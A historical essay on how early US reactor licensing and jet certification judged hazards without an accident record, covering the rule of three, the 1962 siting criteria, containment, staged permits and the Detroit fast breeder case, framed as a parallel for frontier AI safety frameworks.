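# How early reactor licensing and jet certification handled hazards with no accident record

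## The problem of approving a machine that has never had a serious accident

In the 1950s governments began to license nuclear power reactors and jet airliners, which could kill many people at once and which nobody had yet run for long. The British de Havilland Comet carried the first fare-paying jet passengers in May 1952, and American airlines began flying jets with the Boeing 707 in October 1958. Britain's Calder Hall reactors began feeding the national grid in 1956, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania started up at the end of 1957. Officials had to decide whether each design was safe enough for the public before there was an accident record, meaning enough operating history, failures included, to estimate how often and in what ways a technology fails.

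Most safety rules for steam boilers, railways and earlier aircraft were written after something had burst or crashed and investigators had worked out why. Officials in the 1950s already had applications for reactors and jets to rule on, so they had to decide in practice whether a regulator could judge a hazard responsibly before it had caused an accident.

The question has come back with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers write safety frameworks, which are plans for identifying severe risks from a model and deciding when to add safeguards or stop. One objection to regulating the industry through such plans is that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind they address, so developers are guessing and inspectors have no accident history to check the guesses against. Safety plans at refineries and airlines, by contrast, draw on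 decades of accidents that have shown which valves stick and which instruments pilots misread. The objection has some force, but it depends on the assumption that dangerous industries already had accident records when regulation began, and reactors and jets did not.

### What could go wrong in a reactor or a jet

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons to keep this chain reaction steady, while water or gas carries the heat away to make steam. The fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, stay in the fuel. They are intensely radioactive and are the main danger to the public. McCullough, Mills and Teller (1955), in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, estimated that a plant generating 60,000 kilowatts of electricity, small by later standards, would produce about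 100 kilograms of them in a year. A day after shutdown, the radioactivity left in such a plant would still equal that of 300 tons of radium.

Fission products also keep giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped, and control rods cannot stop this. The paper gives a formula for the heat: P = 0.07 × P₀ / t^0.2, where P₀ is the reactor's normal power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown. One second after shutdown, the fuel still gives off 7 percent of full power. After 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, it gives off 0.7 percent, which is 1,750 kilowatts in the paper's example plant (250,000 kilowatts of heat at full power). If the cooling pumps fail, this heat still has to be removed. According to the paper, fuel taken straight out of the Materials Testing Reactor, a government research reactor, would melt from its own heat if left in the open air, but probably would not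 melt in water.

The other way to wreck a reactor is to lose control of the chain reaction. On one set of assumptions in the paper, the power of a large reactor would rise a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds, far too fast for an operator to stop. This would not be a nuclear explosion, and McCullough and colleagues thought it very misleading to liken a runaway reactor to an atom bomb, as a newspaper report of August 1955, *Effect Of "Runaway" Reactors*, did. They worried that a runaway, melting fuel, or a chemical reaction between hot metal and water might break the reactor open and let the fission products out.

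The jet's problem was metal fatigue, the cracking that can occur when a load the metal easily holds once is repeated thousands of times. Jet engines work best at heights where the air is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft pumps air into a sealed cabin. The fuselage swells slightly on every climb and relaxes on every descent. Some propeller airliners already had pressurised cabins, but jets flew higher and put more load on the structure. Cracks usually start somewhere small, such as a rivet hole or the corner of a window, and can grow for a long time before anyone sees them. Because fatigue damage accumulates with use, a fleet can fly for a year or two without trouble and then begin to fail.

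### Why a clean record proves little

If a machine has run n times without a serious accident, statisticians can estimate an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose every run carries the same unknown chance of failure p, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

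Medical researchers use the rule constantly because drug trials and surgical series often end with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) directed it at surgeons who were claiming zero mortality, and compared surgery with aeroplanes, which should not crash either. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, as well as how many patients they watched and for how long, before trusting a count of zero. This advice also applies well outside medicine.

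In 1950, the experts who reviewed reactor hazards for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were worried about a violent runaway at the government's plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they noted that a demonstration that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would dispel their concern. General Electric, which ran Hanford, could not supply it. The rule of three explains why, since supporting a rate of one accident per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) from a clean record alone takes 3 ÷ 0.000001, or three million, accident-free reactor-years. A thousand reactors would need 3,000 years to accumulate that many. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the industry's own body, the World Nuclear Association, puts worldwide commercial experience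 to date at a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Even if all of those years had been accident-free, which they were not, the bound would be only about one in 6,700.

In the mid-1960s the AEC hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the odds of an accident from the operating data then available. Wellock reports that the firm could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that upper limit would allow two major accidents a year. Reactors that dangerous could still look safe for quite a while, since at that rate the chance of getting through the first 100 reactor-years without a major accident is 82 percent. AEC staff later adopted an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident of any kind and one in ten million for any single type. Wellock comments that nobody could verify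 such numbers without generations of operating experience.

Airliners build up operating experience faster than reactors because many copies of one design fly every day, but aviation also requires much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered a system, such as a flight-control computer, whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure in testing is 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

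These figures are optimistic because they assume that every trial is alike. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure changes over time, even more testing is needed. Fatigue makes failure more likely as an airframe ages, so ten thousand flights by young airframes are almost no evidence about old ones. The assumption also failed for early reactors, because the AEC was deliberately encouraging several competing designs. A year without an accident at one plant was therefore weak evidence about the next.

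The rule of three uses only the count of failures, but engineers know much more than that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the Bayesian case that analysts should include everything already known about an event that has not yet occurred, and that falling back on the 95 percent bound out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. This seems right in principle. Engineers in 1955 knew how fast a reactor's leftover heat decays, but such knowledge was hard to turn into a probability. A second estimate for the AEC in the 1960s combined failure data with expert judgment and diagrams of the plant's systems. As Wellock recounts, it produced odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. The regulatory staff concluded that the numbers were useless.

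### What the reactor reviewers said in 1955

McCullough, Mills and Teller were members of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the outside experts who reviewed reactor applications, with McCullough as chairman. They wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. This was a good record, but it left too few accidents for useful statistics, so deciding what risk was acceptable took a certain amount of judgment.

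McCullough and colleagues attributed the fact that no reactor runaway had yet killed anyone to luck, and they warned against counting on more of it. They considered reactor operation "deceptively safe" because a runaway required several serious mistakes, which nobody makes on most days but somebody will make over a long enough period. Until designers built really safe machines, operators would have to run reactors with the "same caution after ten years of safe running as on the very first day".

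Ten years without an accident at a single reactor rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an accident rate worse than about one in four per year (the 3/n shortcut is rough when n is this small). The arithmetic therefore supports the paper's advice, but taken literally the advice goes too far. Over ten years a crew learns which pumps leak and which gauges drift, and the paper itself recommends close daily supervision so that troubles are found early. If someone writes down these minor faults, they may be rather good evidence about the risk of a disaster, even though the absence of a disaster over the same decade is poor evidence.

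Building reactors in remote places could have allowed time to learn, because a reactor in a desert can fail without hurting the public. But power stations have to stand reasonably near the people who buy the power. McCullough and colleagues saw a moral difference between a plant's workers, who accept its dangers knowingly, and its neighbours, who may know nothing about them. They wrote that even with good luck and no deaths, an accident might force the evacuation of a large city or the abandonment of a major watershed. They still wanted reactors built soon, and argued for caution partly because a catastrophe would set the whole technology back.

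### The bodies that had to decide

From 1940, two bodies regulated aircraft safety in the United States. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the airworthiness rules and investigated accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Administration checked each new design against those rules and issued a type certificate if the design complied. The Federal Aviation Agency took over rule-writing and certification at the end of 1958, about two months after the 707 entered service. Britain relied on the Air Registration Board, whose members came largely from the manufacturers, airlines and insurers, to advise the government on whether an aircraft was fit to fly.

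American law required the aviation bodies to encourage air travel as well as police it, but they did not build aeroplanes, whereas the AEC built reactors. Congress had created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and left the agency with three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from it. The AEC kept both the promotional and the safety jobs until 1975.

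Members of Congress had considered separating promotion from regulation. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), they kept the two together because there were too few nuclear engineers to staff two agencies, and because separate agencies might have worked against each other while the technology was so young. The conflict of interest seemed acceptable by comparison. In 1955 Willard Libby, a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), feared that the benefits of atomic energy would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and many colleagues agreed. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that the AEC's three jobs of developing weapons, promoting atomic energy and regulating its safety proved incompatible, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's trust on safety because it put weapons and promotion first.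 Both were historians at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

The double role mattered more because so much of the engineering was unsettled. Walker and Wellock note that in the mid-1950s, experience gave little firm guidance on how radiation changes the materials inside a reactor, how well steel lasts under stress there, or how water reacts with uranium. The AEC therefore could not write universal standards, so it took applications one at a time and relied on the people reviewing them. McCullough told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

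Much of that judgment came from the ACRS. Its predecessor, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, was formed in 1947 and chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. Friends impatient for progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. In 1953 the AEC merged it with a panel on reactor sites to form the ACRS, whose members were part-time consultants, including university scientists, chemical company engineers, a Weather Bureau meteorologist and a man from Travelers Insurance. The AEC added a full-time hazards staff only in April 1955. The official in charge told the commissioners that he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head", as Mazuzan and Walker record.

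The original committee lost its first engineer over whether safeguards had to be based on operating experience. He told Teller that they did, and that the government's reactors were too new for anyone to establish safeguards for them. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Teller thought the committee could not wait for experience. He later wrote that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor's fission products could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst accident they could and to show how their design would prevent it. This procedure grew into the maximum credible accident.

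## Judging reactors by the worst credible accident

At first the Reactor Safeguard Committee relied on empty land to protect the public from the accidents its members imagined. By 1948, Mazuzan and Walker report, they had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that its owner had to control. Engineers usually cite it from WASH-3, the committee's summary report of 1950:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

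Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, which in a large plant is about three times its electrical output. The committee assumed an accident in which half the fission products escaped into the open air in a drifting cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time people would need to leave, and set the boundary at the distance where a person would still receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which can kill.

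McCullough's 1955 example plant made 250,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and dividing by 100 gives the required radius of 5 miles. A reactor of 3,000,000 kilowatts, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, needed just over 17 miles. The 5-mile circle covers 79 square miles, and the 17-mile circle covers about 940, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. The area grows in direct proportion to the power, so an owner saved no land by building one large reactor instead of several small ones with the same total power. The committee also wanted a "hazard area" outside the circle, where people could live but which should contain no large town or important industry. It gave no formula for the outer edge, which depended on local winds, terrain, water and earthquakes.

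The government could find that much land at Hanford or in the Idaho desert, but electricity companies couldn't because they had to build near their customers. Consolidated Edison's Indian Point reactor, 24 miles from New York City, produced 585,000 kilowatts of heat. It would have needed an exclusion radius of 7.6 miles, but the company had only 0.3 miles.

### Containment in place of distance

General Electric found the way round this in the early 1950s while building a submarine reactor for the AEC at West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Schenectady, Troy and Albany. The company put the reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across. The sphere was as tall as an 18-storey building, with inch-thick plates and more than five miles of welding, according to the caption to a company photograph, Google Arts & Culture's *With its 3850 tons of steel in place, the huge sphere*. It was an early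 containment, a sealed structure built around a reactor to hold in radioactivity after an accident. Shippingport had one too, and so did nearly every American power reactor design from then on, except for a few experimental reactors at remote sites and some gas-cooled ones.

McCullough and colleagues had expected little mechanical violence outside the reactor's shielding, even in a bad accident, so a gas-tight building could hold the fission products while they cooled. Operators could then release the gas through scrubbers and a tall stack. Some reactors would need a building strong enough to serve as a pressure vessel. Water-cooled reactors are among them because their water is hot and under pressure, and much of it turns to steam when a pipe breaks.

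In 1956 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether it would be wiser to keep reactors away from towns altogether. Commissioner Libby replied that an absolutely safe reactor was no more possible than an absolutely safe oil refinery. He wrote that the AEC would accept a reactor near a densely populated area if its containment would keep in any significant amount of radioactivity, though always at some "reasonable distance" from major centres. No one at the AEC had worked out how much closer to towns a reactor could be built with a given containment, so reviewers decided plant by plant.

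Judging a reactor by its worst credible accident proved awkward in 1958, when a small reactor was planned for Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant assumed that the whole core melted and that all its radioactive iodine, which the thyroid gland collects, reached the containment. If the containment leaked at its design rate, someone who stayed at the edge of the exclusion area for eight hours, in the path of the cloud, would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid (a rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its biological effect). The AEC's staff and the ACRS agreed that approving such a figure might set far too lax a standard, but they still recommended the site, on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and that the owner acquired more land. The ACRS admitted that this relaxed its earlier practice.

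The commissioners asked the ACRS to compare Elk River with three reactors already approved. The request started a general argument among committee members about whether they could accept serious irradiation of a limited number of people, about twenty-five in the Elk River case. One member remarked that the committee had always assumed the worst credible accident would happen and had never analysed how likely it was.

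### Choosing the accident

According to Mazuzan and Walker, if reviewers planned for the worst conceivable accident, only sites hundreds of miles from a town would be acceptable, but if they assumed that enough safety equipment would work as designed, any site would be. They settled on a standard in between, the maximum credible accident. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defined it as an accident whose hazard no other accident considered credible in the plant's lifetime would exceed. Mazuzan and Walker write that in practice, reviewers looked for the single equipment failure or operating error that would release the most radioactivity.

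For water-cooled reactors, regulators chose a loss-of-coolant accident as the worst credible accident. They assumed that a large pipe would break completely, the water cooling the core would drain out and flash into steam, and the dry fuel would melt from the heat of radioactive decay. They also assumed that some of the fission products would escape into the containment, which would hold.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and the AEC's staff negotiated how much of the core's radioactive material to assume would escape. The ACRS's *Minutes of the Environmental Subcommittee Meeting* (1960) record that its members wanted to assume a release of every fission product in the core. The staff, under the physicist Clifford Beck, proposed 100 percent of the noble gases, 50 percent of the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium. These figures had some physical basis, because noble gases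 such as xenon react with almost nothing and iodine vaporises easily, while most other fission products are solids that tend to stay in the melted fuel. The two sides eventually agreed on 100 percent of the noble gases, 50 percent of the halogens (the chemical family that includes iodine) and 1 percent of the solids, or about 15 percent of the core's total radioactivity.

The subcommittee's draft was also more explicit about how many people an accident might hurt than anything the AEC later published. It capped the number of people who could receive doses in a given range, and the caps rose with the reactor's power. For a reactor of 600 thermal megawatts, no more than 60 people could receive between 200 and 450 rem, and no more than 600 could receive between 50 and 200. The final rule limited the dose to a person at a given boundary and dropped the caps on the number of people.

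### The siting rule of 1962

Beck's first attempt at a written rule, in 1959, suggested exclusion distances of a quarter of a mile for small reactors and up to three-quarters of a mile for large ones. The AEC withdrew it after companies objected that such numbers would stick in the public mind. Then Jamestown, New York, lost a small reactor it had been negotiating for, and city officials complained that the AEC was applying site requirements that had not existed when the talks began. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC pressed for something in writing.

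The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released a new draft in February 1961. *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961) set out three aims. Nobody off the site should suffer serious injury in an unlikely but credible accident. The number of deaths should not be catastrophic even in a worse accident, one "not normally considered credible". The combined radiation dose to everyone exposed should be low. Under the draft, the AEC would also require a more isolated site for a novel design that lacked adequate tests or pilot plants, and the less certain its reviewers were of the reactor's behaviour, the more isolated the site had to be.

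The final rule, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), became Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant started from the assumed release and calculated three distances:

- **Exclusion area.** A person standing on its boundary for the first two hours could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- **Low population zone.** The same two limits applied to a person on its outer boundary for the entire time the radioactive cloud took to pass. The zone had to hold few enough people for the authorities to evacuate or shelter them.
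- **Population centre distance.** The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone.

The 25 rem whole-body figure came from the emergency dose that a national committee on radiation protection let workers receive once in a lifetime. The 300 rem thyroid figure had no such basis, and Mazuzan and Walker call it completely arbitrary. Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, told the ACRS in 1961 that the standards bodies had no accepted emergency figure for the thyroid. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that the usual ratio between thyroid and whole-body limits justified only 150 rem. DiNunno and colleagues meant both numbers as reference values for comparing sites and stressed that neither was an acceptable dose for the public.

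### A worked example

The 1961 draft rule included a sample calculation. Companies feared that its figures would become binding, so the AEC removed the calculation from the rule and published it separately as Technical Information Document 14844 (TID-14844), the paper by DiNunno and colleagues. Its method is simple enough to follow by hand.

After running for a long time, a reactor of one thermal megawatt holds 25,100 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). If half of that escapes into the building, and half of what escapes sticks to walls and equipment, 6,275 curies remain in the air. If the building leaks 0.1 percent of its air per day, or 0.0083 percent in two hours, about 0.52 curies get out in those two hours.

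The weather then dilutes the cloud. The paper assumes a wind of one metre per second in very stable air, a poor mixing condition that occurs between 15 and 25 percent of the time in most of the United States. The wind never changes direction. For someone on the cloud's centre line, the dilution factor is

1 ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

where u is the wind speed and σy and σz measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. At 1,000 metres they come to 50 metres and 8.8 metres, and the factor is 0.00072. A person breathing at a working rate takes in 0.000347 cubic metres of air per second. Multiplying 0.52 by 0.00072 and by 0.000347 gives 0.00000013 curies inhaled. Each curie of inhaled iodine-131 delivers 1.48 million rem to the thyroid, so the dose is 0.19 rem.

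Four other forms of radioactive iodine bring the total thyroid dose at 1,000 metres (0.62 miles) to about 0.355 rem per megawatt of reactor power. A reactor of roughly 850 megawatts would therefore reach the 300-rem limit at that distance. The paper's table gives similar distances, 0.58 miles for 800 megawatts and 0.63 miles for 900.

For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts, the same arithmetic gives an exclusion radius of about 1.4 miles, compared with 17 miles under the old rule. Most of the difference comes from the leak rate. The old rule assumed that half the fission products escaped directly into the open air, while the new calculation assumed that less than 0.01 percent of the building's air leaked out in two hours.

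The outer distances shrank much less. The table stops at 1,500 megawatts, where it gives a low population zone of 13.3 miles and a population centre distance of 17.7. Extending it to 3,000 megawatts gives about 21 and 28 miles, still too far out for a company that wanted to build near a city. But the paper estimated that water sprays and filters inside the containment, which its distance calculation left out, could cut the airborne iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A tenfold cut would make the 3,000-megawatt reactor equivalent, for iodine, to a 300-megawatt one, which needed only 4.5 and 6 miles. The AEC encouraged applicants to make arguments of this kind, each of which replaced distance with equipment that could break down.

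DiNunno and colleagues compared the exclusion distances they calculated with the actual distances at fifteen reactors. The comparison below covers five of those reactors and adds the distance that the 1950 rule would have required for each.

| Reactor | Thermal power (megawatts) | Radius under the 1950 rule (miles) | Radius calculated in 1962 (miles) | Actual radius (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
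| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Yankee, Massachusetts | 485 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Piqua, Ohio | 48 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Four of the fifteen reactors had less land than the calculation called for, and two were closer to a town than it allowed. The AEC accepted Indian Point's small site because the reactor had an unusual double containment. The general agreement between the calculation and the existing sites offers limited reassurance, because the method was designed to match siting practice at the time. If reviewers had been too lenient in the 1950s, a formula built to reproduce their decisions would be too lenient as well.

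### Rules for the design

The siting calculation assumed that the core had already melted. Separate rules dealt with preventing a melt, and an early draft of them appears in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards papers of April 1960. The draft called for at least three physical barriers between the fission products and the public, such as the fuel's metal cladding, the sealed cooling system and the containment. It also required two independent ways of detecting excess power, two independent ways of shutting the reactor down, and an emergency cooling system able to prevent any melting if normal cooling failed.

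Engineers call this duplication redundancy. If a pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts, two pumps will both fail once in ten thousand, provided their failures are independent. But a flooded room or a dead power cable can disable both. In 1955, McCullough and colleagues recommended that instruments monitoring for dangerous faults be at least duplicated, independent of one another, and preferably of different types, since different types are less likely to share a defect.

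The single-failure criterion gave reviewers a way to test redundancy on paper. The reviewer assumes that the accident has happened and that any one component of the safety system has also failed, then checks whether the system can still do its job. If one failure causes others, they count together as one. The criterion is deterministic, meaning that a design must meet a fixed requirement in a stated situation, regardless of how likely that situation is. Reviewers can apply it without knowing how often pumps fail, so it was very useful to regulators who had no failure data. But the test treats a part that fails every month the same as one that fails once a century, and a design can pass it and still be vulnerable to two ordinary faults on the same day.

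The AEC collected such requirements in its General Design Criteria. It issued 27 of them for comment in November 1965 and a revised set of 70 in July 1967, then adopted a final version in February 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. The final version required emergency cooling to work after a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, even if there was a single additional failure and only the plant's own electricity or only the grid's was available. It also required two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, working on different principles. The introduction to the criteria listed several matters that the AEC had not yet settled, including the possibility that redundant parts might fail together for a common reason.

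The underlying principle is defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection and judging each as if the layer before it had failed. Designers had to show that emergency cooling would keep the core from melting. The siting rule then assumed that the core had melted anyway, to test whether the containment and the distance would protect the neighbours. The current siting rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose*, still counts building away from dense population as an important factor.

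The AEC deleted the term "maximum credible accident" from the siting guide before publication but kept the assumed release that went with it. According to Mounfield's *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*, people in the industry went on using the term until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. American regulators came to prefer "design basis accident", meaning a specified accident that a plant must withstand without exceeding set limits. The newer term is more accurate because it describes what the designers had to plan for without implying that nothing worse could happen.

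### The judgment of what was credible

The method depended on somebody deciding which accidents to take seriously. Mazuzan and Walker write that the search for credible accidents frustrated the reviewers because they could never be sure they had considered every possibility. The reviewers also had to judge a site early in a project, before the designers had settled many of the features that would determine how the reactor could fail.

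Looking for the worst single failure or error was an odd way to decide which accidents were credible, since McCullough, the ACRS's own chairman, had warned that a runaway would take several mistakes together. Reviewers who looked only for single causes were likely to miss such a combination. However, the accident they chose for water-cooled reactors involved more than one failure. DiNunno and colleagues pointed out that the core would melt after a pipe break only if the emergency cooling also failed or was too weak.

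"Credible" did not correspond to any probability. DiNunno and colleagues relied on general agreement among experts that a major accident was exceedingly unlikely, and quoted WASH-740, the AEC's 1957 study of accident consequences, in which some of those experts declined to put a number on it. Without a number, practical needs could influence which accidents counted as credible. The reviewers rejected the worst conceivable accident as the standard partly because it would have left no usable sites. That was a reasonable concern, but it had no bearing on whether such an accident could happen.

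Defenders of the method argued, with good reason, that the size of the release mattered more than the list of accidents. The calculation assumed that 15 percent of the core's radioactivity entered the building, whether because of a burst pipe, an operator's mistake or a fault nobody had thought of. An unforeseen accident would therefore do no more harm than the calculated one unless it released more radioactivity. Past reviewers had often assumed 10 percent, and experiments suggested that even this was high for the usual kinds of accident.

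The calculation then added conservative assumptions, chosen to overestimate the dose. DiNunno and colleagues estimated the effect of several of them. Assuming a constant leak rate, when the rate would really fall with the pressure, overstated the dose by a factor of 5 to 10. Assuming that the wind never shifted during a leak lasting days added a factor of 2 to 50. About three-quarters of the time, the weather would be better than assumed, which would lower the dose by a factor of 5 to 1,000. Together, even the lowest of these factors would overstate the dose 50 times. The AEC had also added the population centre distance partly to protect against accidents worse than the credible one.

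I find this persuasive for anything that happens inside an intact containment.

The calculation does not cover a containment that fails or that the radioactivity bypasses. At 0.1 percent a day, a building leaks one part in 12,000 of its air in two hours. If it stood open from the start, up to 12,000 times as much iodine could escape in that time, and cautious weather assumptions cannot reliably make up for a factor that large. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that the consequences would then increase by "many orders of magnitude". They also noted that the release into the building could in theory be six times larger than they had assumed, or 99 times larger for long-lived fission products.

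By 1960 the ACRS was already concerned that fission products could bypass the containment. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the core drives the turbine directly, and in some designs the turbine stood outside the containment. That left only two barriers between the fuel and the public, the cladding and the steam piping. McCullough proposed treating such a plant as equal to one with three barriers only if valves on the steam line could close before any fission products escaped. Beck thought the difference was insignificant, because a large release would develop slowly enough for operators to isolate the reactor. In the mid-1960s, as reactors got larger, reviewers also began to worry that a melting core might itself break the containment.

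One practical advantage of relying on containment was that engineers could test it without an accident record. Although nobody could measure the chance of a meltdown, engineers could pump air into a finished building and measure how fast it leaked. Beck's staff wanted applicants to demonstrate the leak rate they had claimed. The test shows only how the building behaves at the test pressure on the day of the test.

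Leslie Silverman, who chaired the ACRS in 1960, objected to putting the numbers in a regulation. He wrote that nobody could prove them by experiment, and that they might give the public an unwarranted impression of certainty and discourage work on better ones. Beck thought companies would instead do more research, to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors deserved better figures. The AEC sided largely with Beck, though it called the result a guide. In the rule's preamble, it anticipated operating experience that would show how far safety equipment could replace isolation. Newer siting factors came more than thirty years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, applies them only to power reactor applications filed on or after 10 January 1997. Earlier applications remain under the 1962 criteria, including the figure of 300 rem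 to the thyroid.

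## Approval in stages for reactors and jets

In 1955 a company that wanted to build a power reactor could describe it only in outline, and the AEC had few standards to judge it by. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had split approval into two decisions. The AEC issued a construction permit before building began. Once the plant was complete, it decided whether to grant an operating licence, which allowed the owner to load fuel and start the reactor. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Congress took this procedure from the communications law of 1934.

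An applicant for a construction permit had to give the AEC "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. The AEC attached no number to this phrase. Its regulations also allowed a provisional permit, often called a conditional one, when the application still lacked some technical information. In that case, the AEC had to be reasonably sure that the plant would be safe and that the missing information would be supplied. Before issuing an operating licence, it had to make a definite finding that the completed plant would adequately protect the public.

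Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in early 1956 that all the demonstration power reactors would probably need conditional permits for the next few years. The Act encouraged this approach by calling for the least regulation of developmental reactors that public safety allowed. Walker and Wellock write that AEC officials knew it was debatable to let construction start before safety questions were resolved, but saw no alternative if nuclear power was to develop quickly.

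### The fast breeder near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder uses fast-moving neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into new fuel, and PRDC planned to cool its reactor with liquid sodium. The most similar reactor already built was EBR-I, a small government reactor.

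EBR-I had just had an accident. In a stable reactor, a rise in temperature slows the chain reaction, but experiments on EBR-I showed that under some conditions heat sped it up. On 29 November 1955 its scientists ran a test that they knew might melt the fuel. The operator misunderstood the order to shut down and lowered the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown control. The episode took two seconds, and part of the core melted. Analysts later concluded that fuel rods bowing in the heat were to blame.

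In March 1956 Wayne Jens, a physicist working for PRDC, described three imagined accidents to an ACRS subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding material squeezed the core together, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. Jens had not yet calculated the energy of the other two.

In a letter of 6 June, the full ACRS called the reactor a "greater step beyond the existing state of the art" than any other of similar power that industry had proposed. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they had too little information to say that it would be safe there. They doubted that experiments could resolve this by PRDC's planned start-up in 1959 or 1960. They wanted proof that the new design could not behave as EBR-I had, and that melted fuel could not fall together and restart the chain reaction. They also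 wanted the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a larger government breeder that was still being designed. If PRDC finished its reactor, they wanted it to raise the power gradually and take measurements as it did so.

Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee, told the AEC's staff that he was about 95 percent confident in the proposed research, while some of his colleagues were only 50 percent confident. He was more concerned about the lack of a prototype. Brooks expected any new technology to produce surprises, many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. He argued that a prototype is useful mainly because it reveals problems that nobody has thought to plan experiments for.

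The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown, but were more hopeful that PRDC would find the answers in time. The company had promised to run many of the tests the ACRS wanted. In early August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Thomas Murray against. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance. He explained that reasonable assurance might take some time to obtain, and waiting for it could delay a very important programme. The admission was damaging because the AEC's own regulation required reasonable assurance before it issued even a conditional permit.

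The AEC also handled the case badly in public. Five weeks before the vote, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a congressional committee that he planned to attend PRDC's ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. The agency refused to show the ACRS letter to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only in confidence, although a senior official had already given PRDC a copy.

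### The reforms in the Price-Anderson Act

Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, ordered a study of how the AEC licensed reactors. His staff considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it for the time being, mainly because qualified people were still scarce. Anderson then proposed three smaller reforms and attached them to an insurance bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted.

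The bill became the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957. Private insurers were offering up to $60 million of liability cover per reactor, and the Act added $500 million from the government. General Electric had said it would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois without such a law. Anderson's amendments gave the ACRS a permanent basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to protect the insurance provisions. In 1962 Congress stopped requiring a hearing at the operating-licence stage unless someone with an interest in the case asked for one.

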